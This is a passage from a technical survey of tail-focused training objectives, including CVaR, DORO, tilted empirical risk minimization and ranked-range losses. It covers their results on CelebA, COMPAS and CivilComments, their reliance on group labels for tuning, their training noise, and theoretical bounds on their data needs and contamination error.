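| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| DORO with CVaR | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| $\chi^2$ | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| DORO with $\chi^2$ | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

DORO's best result was on CelebA, where the CVaR version raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by two points. The gains on COMPAS were less than a point, and on CivilComments the confidence intervals for DORO and ordinary training overlapped. DORO improved on the corresponding tail-focused method in nearly every comparison, though it lowered the average accuracy of the $\chi^2$ version on CelebA.

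These results rely on group labels. The training algorithm did not use them, but the researchers chose $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ for the highest worst-group accuracy and selected checkpoints using group-labelled validation data. When they instead selected the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on CelebA, DORO's worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, slightly below ordinary training, which fell from 53.9% to 45.8%. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO score did not help. Zhai and colleagues conclude from an earlier theorem that no selection rule without group information can be provably better than choosing the highest average accuracy.

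The best settings for DORO with CVaR also varied widely across datasets, discarding 20% of examples on COMPAS, 0.5% on CelebA and 1% on CivilComments. The smallest group in CivilComments, toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam, has 1,003 examples, or 0.37% of the data. Nothing in the objective prevented DORO from discarding this entire group, but it evidently did not, because even the worst group had an accuracy of 68%.

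### Protecting groups and middle ranges

With group labels, a designer can treat large losses within a group as suspicious and still give extra weight to a group that does badly as a whole. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) does this by averaging exponentials of the losses. For a group $g$ with $|g|$ members, the tilted loss is

$$R_g=\frac1\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i\in g}e^{\tau\ell_i}\Big).$$

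A positive $\tau$ gives high losses more weight, a negative $\tau$ gives them less, and a $\tau$ near zero gives a result close to the ordinary mean. The same formula, with a separate tilt $t$, then combines the groups. In training, each group's weight is proportional to $|g|\,e^{tR_g}$.

Suppose 90% of a minority's records are correct and have a loss of 1, while the other 10% are wrong and have a loss of 21. The group's mean loss is 3, but its tilted loss with $\tau=-1$ is only about 1.1, so the wrong records no longer triple its loss. Now suppose instead that every record in a 5% minority has a loss of 3, while everyone else has a loss of 1. With $t=2$, the minority gets about 74% of the total weight in training.

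This method resembles Roh and colleagues' limits on how far each group can be trimmed, and it too protects only labelled groups. It could not distinguish a neglected tenth of the minority from wrong records. If most of a group's records are wrong, the positive tilt across groups makes the model fit them. The paper reports that the method can significantly outperform its rivals when a dataset has both unequal classes and noisy outliers. A longer version, *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), adds a third level and uses separate tilts for classes and for the annotators who supplied the labels. A negative tilt across annotators could reduce the influence of one who misunderstood the instructions.

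A designer without group labels can score the model on a middle band of the sorted losses. *Sum of Ranked Range Loss for Supervised Learning* (Hu, Ying and colleagues, 2021) ignores a chosen number of the highest losses and averages a chosen number of the next highest. Over a whole dataset, this gives the same score as DORO with CVaR. With 1,000 examples, discarding the 10 highest losses and averaging the next 99 gives CVaR over the worst tenth of the remaining 990.

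Objectives that total the losses over a band of ranks can remove the influence of outliers completely if the share of outliers is known. An earlier version, *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range* (2020), contrasts this with averaging all of the highest losses, which dilutes the influence of outliers but does not remove it. The band total is harder to minimize because it is a difference of two convex functions, which can have false minima. For a band from the 11th to the 109th highest loss, it is the sum of the highest 109 losses minus the sum of the highest 10.

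### What tail penalties cost

Adding a penalty for the tail often lowers average performance. On CelebA, CVaR lowered average accuracy by 12 points and raised worst-group accuracy by about as much. DORO lowered average accuracy much less on the same data, which suggests that part of CVaR's drop came from fitting examples that were not worth fitting.

Training also becomes noisier. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, explain that only a share $\alpha$ of each batch affects the CVaR gradient, and that each of those examples is weighted by $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 1%, a batch of 128 contains 1.3 tail examples on average, each weighted by 100, and about 28% of batches contain none.

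Their remedy is to change how often the learner draws each example. It starts by drawing all examples equally often, then draws those with high losses more often. Training can then use ordinary gradient steps, because the batches come increasingly from the tail. But mislabelled examples usually have high losses too, so the learner would also draw those more often.

Zhai and colleagues blame the errors instead. On COMPAS, the training loss fell steadily while accuracy fluctuated, which they take as a sign that the optimisation was working. Their CelebA figures are consistent with both explanations. The standard deviation of average accuracy across passes through the data was 0.7 points under ordinary training and 11.5 under CVaR. Discarding the top 1% reduced this to 4.0, still well above ordinary training.

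In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) bound how much worse the model that CVaR training finds can be than the best one available when very large losses are possible. If the losses have finite variance, the bound is proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt n)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of cases in the tail and $n$ is the number of training examples. Training on the worst 1% instead of the worst 10% then takes 100 times as much data for the same guarantee. With heavier tails, it can take 1,000 times as much or more. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better without stronger assumptions.

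The error from contamination is also multiplied by $1/\alpha$. If the variance is finite, a share $\varepsilon$ of bad examples adds an error proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\alpha$, even under their most robust method. If 1% of the data is bad and the objective covers the worst 10%, that error is as large as the typical size of the losses, up to a constant factor. The robust method caps the losses, splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the blocks' results. It is mainly a theoretical tool, because its search over models is practical only with few parameters.

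Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which changing one training example can reverse which of two models is chosen from the sample, even though one is clearly better on the whole population. The probability of a reversal shrinks as the dataset grows, but only slowly when the tail is heavy. The case is deliberately awkward and does not show how often such reversals happen in practice.

The threshold where the tail begins can also be unstable. If a group with a loss of 100 grows from 9.9% to 10.1% of inputs and everyone else has a loss of zero, the 90% quantile jumps from 0 to 100, while CVaR over the worst 10% only rises from 99 to 100. A hybrid that mixes the two keeps part of the jump, and it keeps more when $k$ is smaller.

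A penalty on the tail also needs a usable training signal, which RiskPO got for language models only by bundling several problems together.
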